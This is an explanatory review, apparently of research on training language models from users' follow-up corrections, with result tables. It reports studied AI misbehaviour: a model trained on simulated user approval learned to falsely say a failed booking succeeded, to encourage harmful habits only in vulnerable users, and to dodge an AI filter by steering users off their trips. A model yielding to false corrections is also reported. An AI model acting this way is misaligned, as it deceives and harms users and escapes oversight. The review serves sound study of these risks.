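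| New answers based on | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The request and the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved answers to the short questions but made answers to the detailed ones much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to satisfy wishes people haven't yet expressed may follow fully detailed requests less closely.

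### Are the judges missing the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that feedback of this kind is too noisy to help. They deliberately damaged good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. They then asked two models to improve them and varied how much the feedback revealed.

| Feedback | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
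|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem is | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

This experiment comes close to directly comparing narrow and rich feedback. Being told only that something was wrong raised the weaker model's score by 10 points, while a full correction raised it by 32. Some advantage was inevitable because the full correction contained the solution. The experiment also tests repair within a conversation, not training.

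They then looked at pairs in which only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem. A stronger Gemini model, asked which answer was better, often failed to choose the fixed one. On real conversations, it chose the fixed answer in 34% of the pairs from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen3-8B. Judge models were worst at spotting problems that a similar model couldn't fix without help, which suggests that similar models miss the same problems.

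The real-conversation figures are rough because the automatic check for whether an answer was fixed agreed only weakly with human judgment (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The finding also explains only part of the disagreement. It could explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model often preferred answers written without the complaint, but it explains less well why the trained models did worse on WildBench, where they answered new requests that nobody had complained about.

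### One conversation or every conversation

The two studies also differ in which complaints they use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The assistant should change the recipe for that person, but a model that learned to give everyone vegan pasta would be worse. When another model screened the real complaints for lessons that should apply to every user with the same request, it kept 47.9%. A human reviewer checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with 86% of them. If about half of all complaints are personal, training one shared model on all of them will teach it many wrong lessons.

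It helps to check whether the original request already contained what the user is now asking for. "I said YES or NO only" repeats an instruction that the model should have followed for any user. "Make it vegan" adds a new requirement. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the method penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick" in the first draft. They expect the model to write more formal work emails for that user in future. That change is right if the user wanted a formal email all along, but wrong if the user liked the first draft and also needed a version for the director.

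The method ignores changes of subject fairly well. When a user asked for an email and then asked, "What is 27*4?", the probabilities of the email's tokens hardly changed. Requests for revision are harder to handle because they concern the earlier answer, whether or not it was a mistake.

"I meant the jargon" falls between the two. It is evidence about what people mean by "easier", but other users will mean something else, so the best lesson may be to ask. Self-distillation is badly suited to teaching a model to ask. If the assistant had asked "Shorter or plainer?" and the user had said "Plainer", the teacher would rescore the question with the answer already in its context. Asking is unnecessary once the answer is available, so training would probably make the question less likely. The teacher needs to judge what was sensible to say before the user replied, not what would have been best with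 hindsight.

### People who don't correct anything

All these methods learn most from users who object and continue the conversation. About 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations contain no follow-up, so Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't use them. Their method also misses the failures that make users give up or start again in a new chat.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tried to fill this gap by treating a user's departure as a sign of a poor answer and a long reply as a sign of a good one. The paper calls these signals coarse. People also leave when they have what they need, and a long reply may be an angry complaint.

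Jin and colleagues instead summarise a user's earlier conversations and have a reward model choose answers that suit that person. This method can use requests that drew no reaction, but only from users with enough history, and it can't show that a particular answer failed.

### When the user is wrong or easy to please

Some follow-ups teach the model the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for answering requests the models should have refused. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to corrupt the model.

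False corrections are a particular risk for self-distillation, because the teacher resists them no better than the model itself does. In the maths experiment by Lachenmaier and colleagues, Phi-4 sometimes rightly declined to give a number for an unsolvable problem. It abandoned that position in about 3% of cases after the user asked "Are you sure?", but in 23% after the user suggested the answer was 36. If a model gives in too easily, training on such exchanges could teach it to make the mistake without anyone suggesting it.

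Models can also learn to elicit the user reactions that training rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the model got an error when it tried to book a ticket, and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked. In another setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it.

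The model could also single out vulnerable users. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving the rest proper advice. This would barely affect an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect it.

Williams and colleagues simulated these users, and they call some of their set-ups unrealistic. They also rewarded approval directly, as the GPT-4o update did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Self-distillation doesn't, so it does less to train a model to seek a pleased reply. But a user who believes a model's lie that a ticket is booked won't correct it. If that user moves on to hotels, training may even reinforce the lie slightly, because Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes saw weakly positive signals after a change of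 subject.

### How well the safeguards work

Jin and colleagues discard a rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and remove other low-quality examples. On their main test, training without these filters gained only 2.5 points, compared with more than 20 with them. Most of the gain therefore depends on the filters, but they also let a reward model's score override the user's feedback. If the reward model makes the same kinds of errors as the judges in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the filters will remove some of the corrections that could have been most useful for training.

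Williams and colleagues tried two other safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but not reliably. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, which was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

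Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that the teacher reads, such as which kinds of feedback to disregard, but they haven't tested this. The principles would help most with requests that plainly break a rule, and less with false claims that the model can't check.

### Whose correction should count?

People want different things from an answer. In Jin and colleagues' sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones. A shared model that learned from everyone's corrections would drift towards the majority, or towards whoever complained most. But training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten.

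Corrections about taste could instead change the assistant only for the person who made them. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a model play a user who liked brief, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and trained Qwen3-4B on that user's replies. After 50 replies, a judge model preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 replies, the trained model adapted again. The judge was the same model that played the user and had the same written profile, so real people would probably be harder to satisfy.

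Training a model separately for each user keeps one person's taste from affecting everyone else, but it also gives the model more room to tell each person what they want to hear. Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant behaving badly with only one kind of user is very hard to distinguish from one with a planted backdoor. Developers would need to examine what the assistant says to the users it has adapted to, not only how it behaves on average.

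The number of people who make a factual correction is a poor guide to whether it is right. One user who notices a changed sales figure may be right when a thousand others have missed it, and a popular misconception may produce thousands of confident corrections. A developer should check a factual correction against a source before using it to change the model for anyone.
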